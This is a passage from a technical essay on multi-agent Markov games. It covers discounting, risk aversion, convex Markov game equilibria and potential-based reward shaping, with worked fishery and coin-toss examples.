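| Play twice, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But the person faces the same choice tomorrow, so they play again. If they choose the plan that looks best each day, they play every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

A household or a company with several owners has the same difficulty if it is treated as a single player with an average discount factor. Even if each owner discounts exponentially, together they are more impatient about the near future than about the distant future. If two owners with factors of 0.9 and 0.5 each receive one unit, a delay of one step reduces the joint value from 2 to 1.4, as a factor of 0.7 would. The next step of delay multiplies the joint value by 0.76 and the one after by 0.81, and the multiplier gradually approaches 0.9.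 After ten steps the joint value is 0.35, about six times what an average factor of 0.7 implies.

Altruism can take two forms for the same reason. In the fishery with γ = (0.9, 0.2), suppose that agent 1 always restrains. If agent 2 adds w times agent 1's reward to its own utility at each step, it discounts agent 1's future catches by its own factor of 0.2. Restraint is then worth 2.5 + 2.5w and taking is worth 3 + 2w, so agent 2 restrains only if w is at least 1. If agent 2 instead adds w times agent 1's value, discounted by agent 1's own factor of 0.9, restraint is worth 2.5 + 20w and a weight of 0.028 is enough. The first kind of altruist fits the standard definition, but the second generally does not, because it adds up values with different discount factors.

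### Weights that depend on the past

Pitis avoids the impossibility by letting the planner's weights change. After each step, the planner multiplies agent i's weight by γ_i. In the example with 2 and 3, equal weights become 0.9 and 0.5 after one step. The planner then compares 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 with 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, as it did the day before, so it keeps to the plan. On the second day, the procrastinator compares 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for play with 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 for work, so it works.

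The planner's rewards are no longer Markovian, because the same action in the same state has a different value at different times. Adding each agent's current relative weight to the state makes them Markovian again. If the discount factors are constant, these weights depend only on the step number. After t steps, agent 2's weight relative to agent 1's is (γ_2/γ_1)^t, the same multiplier that appeared when agent 2's utility was rewritten with agent 1's discount factor. If such a planner is also a player in a Markov game, it may therefore need a policy that depends on the step number, as Max's counting strategies do.

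The drawback is that the impatient agent soon has almost no weight. After ten steps, agent 2's weight is 0.003 of agent 1's, even if agent 2 still wants things as much as it did at the start. Pitis acknowledges that dynamic consistency, with some mild further assumptions, gives the first period's preferences control over all later ones. He considers this a strong objection to using dynamic consistency for long horizons, especially if different periods represent different generations.

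He proposes two compromises, both of which give up strict dynamic consistency. One is to reset the weights every N steps, which makes the procrastinator play once in every N steps. The other, historical discounting, sets each new weight to η times the updated weight plus 1 − η times the original one, with η between 0 and 1. If the procrastinator's weight on work is held at 1 and η = 0.9, the weight on play after the first step is 0.6, which makes work and play equally attractive. If η is above 0.9 but below 1, the procrastinator plays once and then always works, but old preferences still fade if the procrastinator's preferences change.

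The argument determines only the ratio of the agents' weights, not the planner's own discount factor, which Pitis leaves to future work as an ethical question. Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. If one fishing agent thinks the stock is robust and the other thinks it is fragile, a weighted sum of their values may conflict with preferences they share.

### Objections to the axioms

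Completeness excludes agents that are unable to compare some outcomes, as opposed to being indifferent between them. Bowling and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who discusses whether virtues such as justice and mercy are comparable, and Robert Aumann, who in 1962 developed a utility theory without this axiom.

Independence conflicts with goals that constrain an average. Suppose a boat owner wants the largest expected catch, provided that the expected change in the fish stock is not negative.

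| Option | Catch | Change in stock |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate fishing | 4 | 0 |
| Heavy fishing | 10 | −1 |
| Staying in harbour | 0 | +1 |

The owner prefers moderate fishing to heavy fishing because heavy fishing violates the constraint. When each is mixed equally with staying in harbour, the moderate mixture has an expected catch of 2, and the heavy one has an expected catch of 5 and no expected loss of stock. Both mixtures satisfy the constraint, so the owner now prefers the heavy one, reversing the original order. Bowling and colleagues show with a similar example that such goals can also violate continuity. Regulators set limits on averages, so it seems hasty to dismiss these goals as irrational.

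An agent that regards some outcome as infinitely bad violates only the continuity axiom. An agent that loses 1,000 from a collapse and gains 1 from taking a catch accepts any risk of collapse below 0.1 per cent, whereas one that regards collapse as infinitely bad accepts no additional risk for any catch. Shakerinava and colleagues represent the latter agent's preferences with two numbers, the probability of avoiding the disaster and the expected reward if it is avoided. The agent compares expected rewards only when the probabilities are equal. A single agent of this kind still has an optimal stationary policy under suitable discounting. Fink's existence proof does not cover a game between such agents, however, because it uses values that are single numbers and change continuously with the policies.

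The fifth axiom excludes some attitudes to risk, such as preferring a total reward that varies little, because they make the agent's best next action depend on the rewards it has already received.

A more general objection is that people often violate the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person can have a rational goal and pursue it badly. This is a fair defence of the reward hypothesis, which is about goals. But it is less helpful for predicting play in a Markov game, because the other agents have to respond to what a person does, including the mistakes.

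## Risk aversion and goals that do not add up over time

An analyst can apply a risk-averse utility function to the reward at each step and add up the results, or apply it to the total reward. The first method fits the standard definition of value, because U_i can be any function of the current reward. Under the second, the agent's goal is E[U(Σ γ^t r_t)], which is generally not a discounted sum of utilities that depend only on the current state and actions.

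### One coin toss or many

Suppose γ = 0.5, and an agent either tosses one coin to decide whether it gets 1 at every step or 0 at every step, or tosses a fresh coin at each step. Either way, the chance of getting 1 at any given step is one half. The expected value of a per-step utility u is therefore [u(0) + u(1)]/2 at each step, and both arrangements have a discounted expected utility of u(0) + u(1).

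If the utility of a total x is U(x) = x − x²/4, a single toss has an expected utility of 0.5, because it gives a total of 2 or 0, with utilities of 1 and 0. With fresh tosses, the total is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. Its mean is 1 and the mean of its square is 4/3, so the expected utility is 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.667.

The difference matters when agents choose how to share something. Suppose that in every round, two agents with this utility function allocate an indivisible prize worth 1.

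| Allocation | Each agent's expected total | Each agent's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| One toss decides who gets every prize | 1 | 0.5 |
| A fresh toss decides each prize | 1 | 0.667 |
| The agents take turns, and a toss decides who starts | 1 | 0.722 |
| One agent gets the first prize and the other gets all the rest | 1 | 0.75 |

Under the standard sum, the four allocations are equally good. The last one is best for both agents because it removes all uncertainty, but the agent who got the first prize then has to let the other take everything else, which it may refuse to do.

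A preference for fresh tosses is a form of correlation aversion. *Intertemporal Hedging and Trade in Repeated Games with Recursive Utility* (Kochov and Song, 2023) obtains it without applying a utility function to the total. It lets the discount factor depend on the current actions, as the fifth axiom in the previous section also allows. Suppose the factor is 0.4 after a reward of 1 and 0.6 after a reward of 0. Getting 1 forever is then worth 1/(1 − 0.4) = 1.67, so the single toss is worth half that, 0.83. Fresh tosses satisfy V = 0.5 + 0.5V and are worth 1. If the two factors are swapped, the single toss is worth 1.25 and fresh tosses are still worth 1, so the agent prefers the single toss. The equal ranking under a per-step utility therefore depends on a constant discount factor. Fink's existence proof still works with varying factors, as long as the largest is below 1.

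Kochov and Song found that these attitudes change the outcomes of repeated games even if the players have identical preferences. Correlation-averse players can gain by spreading risk over time, so more payoffs are feasible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, taking turns defecting can be efficient for them.

Players who prefer correlated outcomes have the opposite problem. Suppose the players want to average the payoffs from mutual cooperation and from player 1 cooperating alone. With standard preferences, they can toss a coin in every round, and player 1's prospects never get worse. Players who prefer correlation would rather have one toss that settles every round. Player 1 may then learn at the start that it must cooperate alone forever, and it will defect however patient it is. Kochov and Song conclude that constant mutual cooperation is the only efficient outcome that such players can sustain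 in a subgame perfect equilibrium, a strategy profile that remains a Nash equilibrium after every history.

### What a best response has to remember

Suppose an agent applies U(x) = x − x²/4 to its total discounted reward, with γ = 0.5. It receives a reward of either 0 or 1 at step 0. At step 1, the last step, it chooses between a sure reward of 0.44 and an even chance of 1 or 0.

| Reward at step 0 | Utility of the sure reward | Expected utility of the gamble | Choice |
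|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.208 | 0.219 | gamble |
| 1 | 0.848 | 0.844 | sure reward |

This agent becomes more cautious as its total grows, but with a square-root utility it would become less cautious. In both cases, a policy that depends only on the original state can't be optimal for every total.

*Partially Observable Discrete-Time Discounted Markov Games with General Utility* (Bhabak and Saha, 2022) solves this problem by adding two numbers to the state: the discounted reward so far, x, and the weight on the next reward, z. After a reward of r, x becomes x + zr and z becomes γz. The agent receives nothing during play and U(x) at the end, so it again maximizes an ordinary expected reward. Part of the state is hidden in these games, and the players keep a probability distribution over the hidden part and x.

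Bhabak and Saha prove that these games have a value and optimal policies, for both finite and infinite horizons. But their player 2 minimises the same expected utility that player 1 maximises, so if player 1 is risk-averse, player 2 must be risk-seeking. The theorem does not cover two risk-averse opponents, because their interests are not exactly opposed.

For agents with arbitrary utilities of this kind, one can adapt Fink's theorem. Let agent i's utility at step t be

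[U_i(x_i + γ_i^t r_i) − U_i(x_i)] / γ_i^t.

The numerator is the increase in U_i at that step, so the discounted sum is U_i(total) − U_i(0). If the slope of U_i is bounded, so are the per-step utilities, and an equilibrium exists by Fink's remark about countably many states. The state must include the step number and every agent's total, because a rival's next action may depend on the rival's own total. The number of states grows quickly. For example, ten tosses of the coin with γ = 0.5 can produce 1,024 different totals.

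Exponential utility, U(x) = −e^(−kx), is an exception. Past rewards only multiply the utility of every option by the same positive number, so the agent can ignore them. It still has to know the step number, because at step t it behaves as if its risk aversion were kγ^t. With γ = 0.5, its risk aversion after ten steps is about a thousandth of what it was at the start.

In the fishery, both pure equilibria remain equilibria if the agents apply an increasing utility function to their totals. When the partner's actions are certain, each deterministic plan gives a fixed total, and an increasing function does not change the order of these totals. Mutual restraint still requires discount factors of at least 1/3.

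The mixed equilibrium changes when agent 1 is risk averse. Suppose γ_1 = 0.9 and agent 1's utility is the square root of its total. Taking at the first step gives it utility √3. Restraining at that step and taking at the next gives it √4.7 if agent 2 also restrains at the first step and √2 otherwise. Agent 1 is indifferent if agent 2 restrains with probability 0.422, compared with 0.370 in the standard model. At the next step agent 1 already has 2, and the required probability falls to 0.400. It then falls to 0.390 and approaches 0.370 as the remaining stakes become small compared with the total. No stationary policy of agent 2 can therefore keep agent 1 indifferent at every step. Agent 1's risk aversion affects agent 2's behaviour, as agent 1's patience did.

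### Utility as a function of frequencies

Gemp, Haupt and colleagues (2024), in *Convex Markov Games*, generalise the definition in another direction. They make utility a function of how often an agent takes each action in each state. These frequencies form its occupancy measure,

λ_i(s, a_i) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t P(agent i is in state s and takes action a_i at step t).

If utility is a weighted sum of the frequencies, with rewards as the weights, the game is an ordinary Markov game. In a convex Markov game, utility can be any continuous function that is concave in the agent's own frequencies, so an agent can aim to explore many states, imitate a recorded pattern of behaviour or treat others fairly.

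Gemp and colleagues also mention risk aversion, but an occupancy measure contains only average frequencies. In both coin-toss arrangements, the agent gets 1 half the time on average. No function of these frequencies can distinguish the two arrangements, so the model cannot represent a dislike of variable totals unless the state also records the total. It can still represent a preference for entering a dangerous state less often.

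Concave utility complicates the existence proof. Suppose a boat leaves harbour with probability p and, once at sea, casts its net with probability q. The game then ends. With γ = 0.5, the frequency of casting is 0.5 × 0.5 × pq = pq/4. The owner wants to match another boat's frequency of 1/16, so the utility is −(pq/4 − 1/16)². Every policy with pq = 1/4 is a best response.

| Policy | p | q | pq |
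|---|---|---|---|
| Always leave, seldom cast | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Seldom leave, always cast | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Average of the two policies | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.39 |
| Policy that gives the average of their frequencies | 0.625 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

The average of two best policies is not a best policy, so the set of best responses is not convex and Kakutani's theorem does not apply. Fink's proof also requires a fixed value for each state, and being at sea has none because the benefit of casting depends on how often the boat leaves harbour.

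Gemp and colleagues nevertheless proved that an equilibrium in stationary policies exists. The best-response sets are convex in the space of frequencies. In the space of policies they are not convex, but they are contractible, meaning that each can shrink continuously to a point. A fixed-point theorem by Debreu requires only contractibility, which is weaker than convexity.

Their method for finding approximate equilibria is not guaranteed to converge, but it performed well in experiments. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, it found policies that were close to observed human play but gave each player a higher utility. Under these policies, the most a player could gain by deviating was about a thousandth of what it was under the human play.

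### The 2026 existence theorem

Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Convex Markov Games and Beyond*, let each agent's utility depend on every agent's frequencies. This covers, for example, patrol boats that want their combined visits to match a target pattern. They prove that a Nash equilibrium in stationary policies exists under these assumptions:

- There are finitely many agents, states and actions.
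- Each utility function is differentiable and jointly concave in all the agents' frequencies. This excludes, for example, the product of two agents' frequencies.
- Every state has a positive frequency under every policy profile, which is always true if play can start in any state.

The proof also needs the utilities' gradients to be continuous, which they derive from an additional smoothness assumption.

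Their proof replaces best responses with small improvements:

1. Fix a policy profile and treat the slopes of agent i's utility with respect to the frequencies as rewards. Because the utility is concave, a deviation cannot gain more than these rewards predict.
2. With the other agents' policies fixed, these rewards define an ordinary Markov decision process. In such a process, the gain from any deviation is at most a constant times the largest gain that the gradient predicts.
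3. If no small change in agent i's policy helps to first order, no large change helps either. The equilibria are therefore exactly the profiles where every agent's gradient points to no improvement.
4. Let every agent take a small step along its gradient and, if necessary, return to the nearest valid policy. This is a continuous map from the set of policy profiles to itself, so Brouwer's theorem gives it a fixed point, which is an equilibrium.

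Brouwer's theorem applies to maps that send each point to a single point, so the shape of the best-response sets no longer matters. The same proof also works for ordinary Markov games, as an alternative to Fink's.

The boat example shows why every state needs a positive frequency. If the boat always starts in harbour and p = q = 0, changing either probability on its own has no effect on pq, so the gradient is zero even though the policy is not optimal. If the boat sometimes starts at sea, raising q alone helps, so the gradient at p = q = 0 is no longer zero.

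Barakat and colleagues also claim that a Markov perfect equilibrium exists, but their proof only covers one starting state at a time, and the boat is a counterexample to the claim. For a start in harbour, the best policies have pq = 1/4. For a start at sea, the frequency of casting is q/2, so the best policy has q = 1/8. No policy satisfies both conditions, because pq cannot exceed q. The theorem therefore guarantees a Nash equilibrium for a given starting state, but not a stationary policy that remains optimal if an agent re-evaluates the same goal from a later state.

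Their learning result covers potential games, in which a single function gives the amount any agent gains by changing its policy. The main example is a team with identical utilities. If all agents follow their gradients simultaneously, the average amount an agent could gain by deviating approaches zero. With exact gradients, halving the permitted error takes about four times as many iterations. When agents learn from sampled play, halving the error takes about 16 times as much data with a simulator that can start anywhere, and about 32 times as much without one.

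The number of iterations depends on the number of actions summed over the agents. Ten agents with five actions each have 50 actions in total but almost ten million joint actions. However, the agents generally have to share estimates of their frequencies. Barakat and colleagues also acknowledge that the potential condition is restrictive when interests differ. For games that do not meet this condition, their theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists but does not give an efficient way to find it.

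### Risk measured one step at a time

Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, keep the recursive calculation of values and change how an agent evaluates uncertainty at each step. They use convex risk measures, which can be written as

risk of X = max over p of { E_p[−X] − D(p, π_−i) }.

The agent evaluates outcomes as if an adversary replaced the other agents' action probabilities π_−i with probabilities p that are worse for the agent, and incurred a penalty D for deviating from π_−i. A common penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, divided by the agent's risk aversion τ. An even chance of 1 or 0 is then worth 0.38 to the agent when τ = 1 and 0.07 when τ = 10. As τ approaches 0, the value approaches the ordinary expectation of 0.5.

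Mazumdar and colleagues study games that end after a fixed number of steps. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (Zhang and Mazumdar, 2025) extends the model to discounted games that never end. If another agent's random actions produce the coin tosses from the start of this section, measuring risk at each step gives a different result from measuring it on the total. The table uses τ = 1 and γ = 0.5.

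| How the agent evaluates the tosses | One toss | Fresh tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Expected sum | 1 | 1 |
| Risk measured on the total | 0.566 | 0.839 |
| Risk measured at each step | 0.566 | 0.760 |

Measuring risk at each step captures some correlation aversion, but it gives fresh tosses a lower value than measuring the risk of the total does, because it evaluates each toss at full size and then discounts the result for delay. In the discounted total, a later toss is a smaller gamble, and the agent is almost neutral towards small gambles. With risk measured at each step, however, the agent does not need to know its past rewards or the step number. Past rewards add the same amount to every outcome, so they do not change its choice, and the agent evaluates a gamble the same way at every step.

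Mazumdar and colleagues assume that agents are averse to randomness in the environment and in other agents' actions, but not in their own. They need this assumption because Fiat and Papadimitriou showed in 2010 that an equilibrium may not exist if players also dislike their own randomness.

Risk aversion can also make a zero-sum game stop being zero-sum. Suppose player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if they choose the same action, and player 2 chooses the first action with probability 0.3. If player 1 raises its probability of choosing the first action from 0.1 to 0.4, its expected reward falls from 0.66 to 0.54. But with τ = 10, its risk-adjusted value rises from 0.22 to 0.49, because its expected reward depends less on what player 2 does. Player 2 also gains, because its expected loss falls.

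### Why noisy choices make equilibrium easier to compute

Risk aversion alone does not make equilibria easy to compute, so Mazumdar and colleagues also assume bounded rationality. Each agent plays a quantal response, which means it chooses better actions more often but never optimises perfectly. A parameter ε measures the noise in its choices. They call the result a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium.

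For two players, the condition for easy computation is

ε_1 ε_2 ≥ ξ_1 ξ_2,

where ξ_i depends on agent i's risk measure and on the form of the noise. With the Kullback–Leibler penalty and a logarithmic form of noise, which their experiments use, ξ_i = 1/τ_i. The condition then becomes ε_1τ_1 × ε_2τ_2 ≥ 1. More noise and more risk aversion both help, and the payoffs of the game do not appear at all.

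We can treat each agent's imagined adversary as an additional player. Whatever an agent gains from its payoff matrix, its adversary loses, so these terms cancel even if the original game is not zero-sum. The penalty D still links each adversary to the other real agent. If the choices are noisy enough, the noise terms outweigh this link, and the four-player game behaves like a zero-sum game. In particular, the agents' average strategies in any coarse correlated equilibrium form an equilibrium of the risk-adjusted game. No-regret learning, in which a player eventually does about as well as its best fixed strategy in hindsight, finds a coarse correlated equilibrium. If the game has a last step, we can solve that step this way and work backwards.

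The required noise can be substantial. If both agents have τ = 1, for example, ε = 1 meets the condition, but an agent with this much noise chooses a reward of 1 over a reward of 0 only 62 per cent of the time. With τ = 10, ε = 0.1 is enough, and the agent chooses the larger reward 91 per cent of the time, but it values a 50 per cent chance of a reward of 1 at only 0.07.

Mazumdar and colleagues found parameters that meet their condition and reproduce people's average play in 13 laboratory games to within 1 per cent. This makes the condition more plausible as a description of people. But they fitted the parameters to each game separately, so the result does not show that one set would predict play in a new game.

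In games without a last step, Zhang and Mazumdar recover something like Shapley's contraction argument. Under a slightly stronger condition on noise and risk aversion, the one-shot game in each state has a unique equilibrium, which changes only gradually with the payoffs. Repeatedly solving these games therefore converges to a single answer if the common discount factor is below a bound. If the agents are too patient, small errors in future values may shift the equilibrium enough to prevent convergence. *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (2026) develops another learning method for the same kind of equilibrium and assumes that each one-shot game has a unique equilibrium.

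Tian, Sun and Tomizuka (2020), in *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games*, avoid the fixed-point problem by not requiring an equilibrium. A level-1 agent responds to a simple level-0 policy, a level-2 agent responds to a level-1 agent, and so on, so each calculation involves only one decision-maker. The agents evaluate gambles with cumulative prospect theory, in which people overweight small probabilities and treat losses differently from gains. But the convergence proof requires every reward to be at least 1, so it does not cover losses. The predictions also depend on the choice of level-0 policy and on each agent's assumed level, and an agent's beliefs about the others need not be correct.

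## Bonuses and transfers that change the equilibria, and those that do not

The game in rewards and the game in utilities have the same equilibria if utility differs from reward only in ways that never affect a best response. Some additions to the reward leave the equilibria unchanged however large they are, while others change them even when small.

### Changes of scale

Suppose agent i's utility is U_i = c_i r_i + d_i, where c_i is a positive number and d_i is any constant. Under every policy profile, its value is then

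c_i × (discounted expected sum of rewards) + d_i/(1 − γ_i).

Multiplying agent i's expected utility by a positive constant does not change its best responses, and neither does adding the last term, which is the same for all profiles. This holds for each agent separately, so the two games have the same Nash, Markov perfect and coarse correlated equilibria even if c_i and d_i differ between agents.

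To be sure of leaving the equilibria unchanged, a constant bonus must continue over the agent's whole horizon. Suppose an experimenter pays each fishing agent a fee of d per step but ends the session when the stock collapses. For an agent with γ_i = 0.2 whose partner always restrains, restraint is now worth (2 + d)/0.8 and taking is worth 3 + d, so a fee of 2 or more makes restraint at least as good. If the fee continued after the collapse, it would add 1.25d to both values and would not affect the agent's choice.

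In a one-shot game, one can also add to a player's payoff any amount that depends only on what the others do without changing the equilibria, because the player cannot influence that amount. In *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, Tewolde (2021) proves that, among transformations that convert each player's payoff in each cell of the game separately, only changes of scale combined with such additions preserve the equilibria of every game. Designers of teams use such an addition when they reward agent i with the team's reward minus what the team would have earned if agent i had taken some default action. As Garrido-Merchán explains, this difference measures agent i's contribution and preserves the pure equilibria of the team's one-shot game. In a Markov game, the same addition may change the equilibria, since what the others do later can depend on what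 agent i does now.

### Potential-based shaping

A learning agent that receives a reward only at the end of a long task learns slowly, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way. This is called reward shaping. In potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced for single agents in 1999, the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from s to s′

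F_i(s, s′) = γ_iΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over the first two steps, the discounted additions are

γ_iΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0) + γ_i[γ_iΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] = γ_i²Φ(s_2) − Φ(s_0).

The potentials of all states between the first and the last cancel, so after T steps the sum is γ_i^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_0). If the potential is bounded, the first term goes to zero as T grows, and the additions sum to −Φ(s_0) whatever the agents do. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the boundedness condition explicitly, and it always holds with finitely many states. Shaping therefore shifts agent i's value by the same amount under every profile, so no deviation becomes more or less profitable. The cancellation occurs in every history, so the argument also covers policies with memory.

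For example, suppose agent 2 in the fishery has γ_2 = 0.2, and a healthy stock has a potential of 10 and a collapsed one a potential of 0. Restraint keeps the stock healthy, so it adds 0.2 × 10 − 10 = −8 to the agent's reward, while taking adds −10. The reward in the current step is then −6 for restraint and −7 for taking. But restraint also gives −6 at every later step, for a total discounted value of −6/0.8 = −7.5, while taking gives nothing more, so its value stays at −7. Taking is still better by 0.5, as it was without the potential, when the values were 2.5 for restraint and 3 for taking.

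Devlin and Kudenko (2011) used this cancellation in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* to prove that shaping leaves the Nash equilibria of a stochastic game unchanged, no matter how many agents receive it. Their later paper, *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, covers potentials that change over time. The cancellation still works for these if each step subtracts the same number that the previous step added.

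Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, also proved a converse: if a bonus for moving between states does not have the potential form, it changes the equilibria of some game. In their construction, an agent can reach a resting place directly or by a route with one extra stop. Suppose the direct route gives a reward of 0.5 and the detour gives none, and a designer adds a bonus of 1 for reaching the extra stop. The agent's preference then shifts from the direct route by 0.5 to the detour by 0.5. Such a bonus doesn't always change a game's equilibria. If the direct route gave a reward of 2, the agent would still take it.

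Lu and colleagues also require a potential of 0 in any state where play ends. Suppose a designer gives the collapsed stock a potential of −10 and the healthy stock a potential of 0. Agent 2 then loses 0.2 × 10 = 2 when it takes. If play continues, it receives a bonus of −2 + 10 = 8 at every later step. These bonuses are worth 2 when discounted to the moment of taking, so they cancel the loss. If play ends at the collapse, agent 2 never receives them, and taking is worth 1, less than the 2.5 from restraint.

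Neither result covers an agent that applies a curved utility function to its total reward, because shaping changes that total by −Φ(s_0), which may change the agent's attitude to risk.

### Why the agent's own discount factor matters

The potentials cancel only if the factor in F_i equals the agent's own discount factor, γ_i. If the designer uses another factor g, each step leaves a remainder of (g − γ_i)Φ(s′), which works like an ordinary bonus for reaching states with a high potential.

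When agents differ in patience, a designer can easily change the equilibria by using the same g for all of them. With γ = (0.9, 0.2) and the potentials of 10 and 0, the designer might use g = 0.9 for both agents. Agent 2's addition is then −1 for restraint and −10 for taking. Restraint is worth (2 − 1)/0.8 = 1.25 and taking is worth −7, so agent 2 restrains, and mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium that the original game does not have. A potential of only 0.57 for the healthy stock would be enough. If the designer used g = 0.2 for both agents, agent 1 would get −6 at every step from restraint against a partner who restrains, worth −60 in total, so it would prefer to take for −7. No common factor is right for both agents. Lu and colleagues avoid this problem because their games have a single discount factor.

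Designers sometimes ignore the requirement even when all agents share a factor. In *SAT-MARL* (2020), a study of training several agents to meet a specification, the shaping used a factor of 1 while the agents mostly learned with 0.95. An agent that moves from a state with potential 0 to one with potential Φ, and stays there, therefore gains Φ. Correct shaping would give it 0.95Φ for the move and subtract 0.05Φ at each later step, which adds up to zero after discounting. *SAT-MARL* reports that the practical effect was negligible in its case, but it may not be in a game where two actions are nearly equally good.

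### The same equilibria can be learned with different frequency

Shaping changes what agents experience while learning, so it can change which equilibrium they reach. Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this with a game in which agent 1 first chooses between a safe branch, with a reward of 9, and a risky one. On the risky branch, the two agents get 10 if they choose the same action and −10 otherwise. Playing safe is an equilibrium, and so is coordinating on either of the two actions.

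| Addition to the rewards | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| None | coordination in 72 per cent of cases |
| Potential that is high where they coordinate | coordination in 100 per cent |
| Potential that is high where they fail to coordinate | the safe branch |
| Bonus without the potential form, largest for failing to coordinate | failing to coordinate |

Even the badly chosen potential led to an equilibrium of the original game, although a less rewarding one. Only the bonus without the potential form led the agents to behavior that is not an equilibrium. Devlin and Kudenko also proved that, for a common type of learner that estimates each action's value, shaping has exactly the same effect as raising the initial estimates by Φ(s). Initial estimates often determine which equilibrium learners reach, so a designer who adds a potential to speed up learning may also be selecting an equilibrium.

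Learning can go wrong even with a single agent. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) tested potentials in a grid world with a strip of deadly lava. One was the negative straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start. Because the potential must be 0 wherever play ends, stepping into the lava from halfway along the path immediately added about 0.5 to the reward, while the best step towards the goal added about 0.12. The discounted additions sum to the same total whether the agent reaches the goal or dies, so the best policy still avoids the lava. But early in training, agents with this potential died in the lava more than twice as often. A potential based on the shortest walkable path sped up learning. With a progress bonus that lacked the potential form, none of 20 runs learned the task.

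### Two bonuses in the fishery

Suppose agent 2 receives an actual bonus of b instead of shaping. Agent 2 could receive the bonus whenever it restrains while the stock is healthy, or whenever agent 1 does so. The table assumes that γ_2 = 0.2 and that agent 1 always restrains.

| Change to agent 2's utility | Always restraining | Taking at once | Restraint is at least as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 3 | no |
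| Shaping with potentials 10 and 0 | −7.5 | −7 | no |
| Bonus b for its own restraint | 2.5 + 1.25b | 3 | if b ≥ 0.4 |
| Bonus b for agent 1's restraint | 2.5 + 1.25b | 3 + b | if b ≥ 2 |

With γ_1 = 0.9, agent 1 is willing to restrain as long as agent 2 does, so either bonus makes mutual restraint an equilibrium once it reaches the threshold.

The bonus agent 2 gets for agent 1's restraint can change agent 2's best response in the fishery. It couldn't do so in a one-shot game, because it depends only on agent 1's action. In the fishery, agent 2 gets the current bonus whether it restrains or takes, but if it takes, the stock collapses and agent 1 has nothing left to restrain from, so the later bonuses stop. Those bonuses are worth 0.2b/0.8 = 0.25b today, and agent 2 gives up 0.5 by restraining, so b must be at least 2 for restraint to be a best response. This doesn't contradict Tewolde's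 theorem, because when the Markov game is written as a one-shot game in which each agent chooses a whole policy, agent 2's total bonus depends on both policies.

Only the bonus for agent 2's own restraint can remove the mutual-taking equilibrium. With that bonus, if agent 1 takes, agent 2 gets 2 + b by restraining and 3 by taking. When b > 1, agent 2 therefore restrains whatever agent 1 does, and mutual restraint is the only equilibrium outcome. With the bonus for agent 1's restraint, agent 2 gets no bonus when agent 1 takes and still prefers 3 to 2, so mutual taking remains an equilibrium. Even if this bonus makes cooperation stable, the agents may not cooperate.

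Altruism has a similar effect. While agent 1 restrains, it receives 2 per step. If agent 2 weights agent 1's reward by w, agent 2 gains 2w per step, as it would from a bonus of b = 2w. The bonus threshold of 2 therefore corresponds to the threshold of w = 1 found earlier for an altruist who discounts agent 1's rewards with its own discount factor. The equivalence holds only while agent 1 restrains. If agent 1 takes, an altruistic agent 2 gains 3w from agent 1's catch, whereas the bonus adds nothing, although agent 2 takes under either altruism or the bonus.

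### Exchanging shares of the reward

Somebody has to pay for a bonus, and altruism has to be part of the agent, as it is for agents with a social value orientation. Alternatively, the agents can redistribute the rewards the game already pays. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, study a contract in which each of n agents keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others:

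r_i′ = s r_i + [(1 − s)/(n − 1)] × (sum of the others' rewards).

Dividing this by s does not change the equilibria, since it is only a change of scale. The result is r_i + w × (sum of the others' rewards), where

w = (1 − s)/[(n − 1)s].

Agents who exchange rewards in this way therefore have the same equilibria as agents who each give every other agent's reward a weight of w. The two cases differ in what the agents end up with, because the contract moves actual payments between agents.

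Willis and colleagues call a game a social dilemma if cooperation by any agent always raises the total reward, each agent can sometimes gain by defecting, and all agents prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The contract resolves the dilemma if it makes cooperation each agent's best action whatever the others do. The largest share that agents can keep while this holds is the game's self-interest level, s*. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gains 1 by defecting and gives the other player 3 by cooperating. Under the contract, a player gains s by defecting and 3(1 − s) by cooperating, so s* = 3/4, which corresponds to w = 1/3.

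A level of 1/n is always low enough in such a game, because each agent then receives the average reward and wants to maximise the total. Agents can sometimes keep more by choosing whom they share with. In a version with three players in a circle, each player's cooperation gives 3 to the next. If everyone shares equally with both others, s* is 3/5, but everyone can keep 3/4 if each player shares only with the one whose cooperation benefits it.

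Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number does not change the self-interest level, but multiplying only one player's rewards can. If player 2's rewards in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma are doubled, player 1 gains s by defecting and 6(1 − s) by cooperating, while player 2 gains 2s by defecting and 3(1 − s) by cooperating. The level falls from 3/4 to 3/5, although the equilibria without a contract do not change. Willis and colleagues therefore assume that all players value a common currency equally. Without that assumption, equivalent descriptions of one game would have different self-interest levels.

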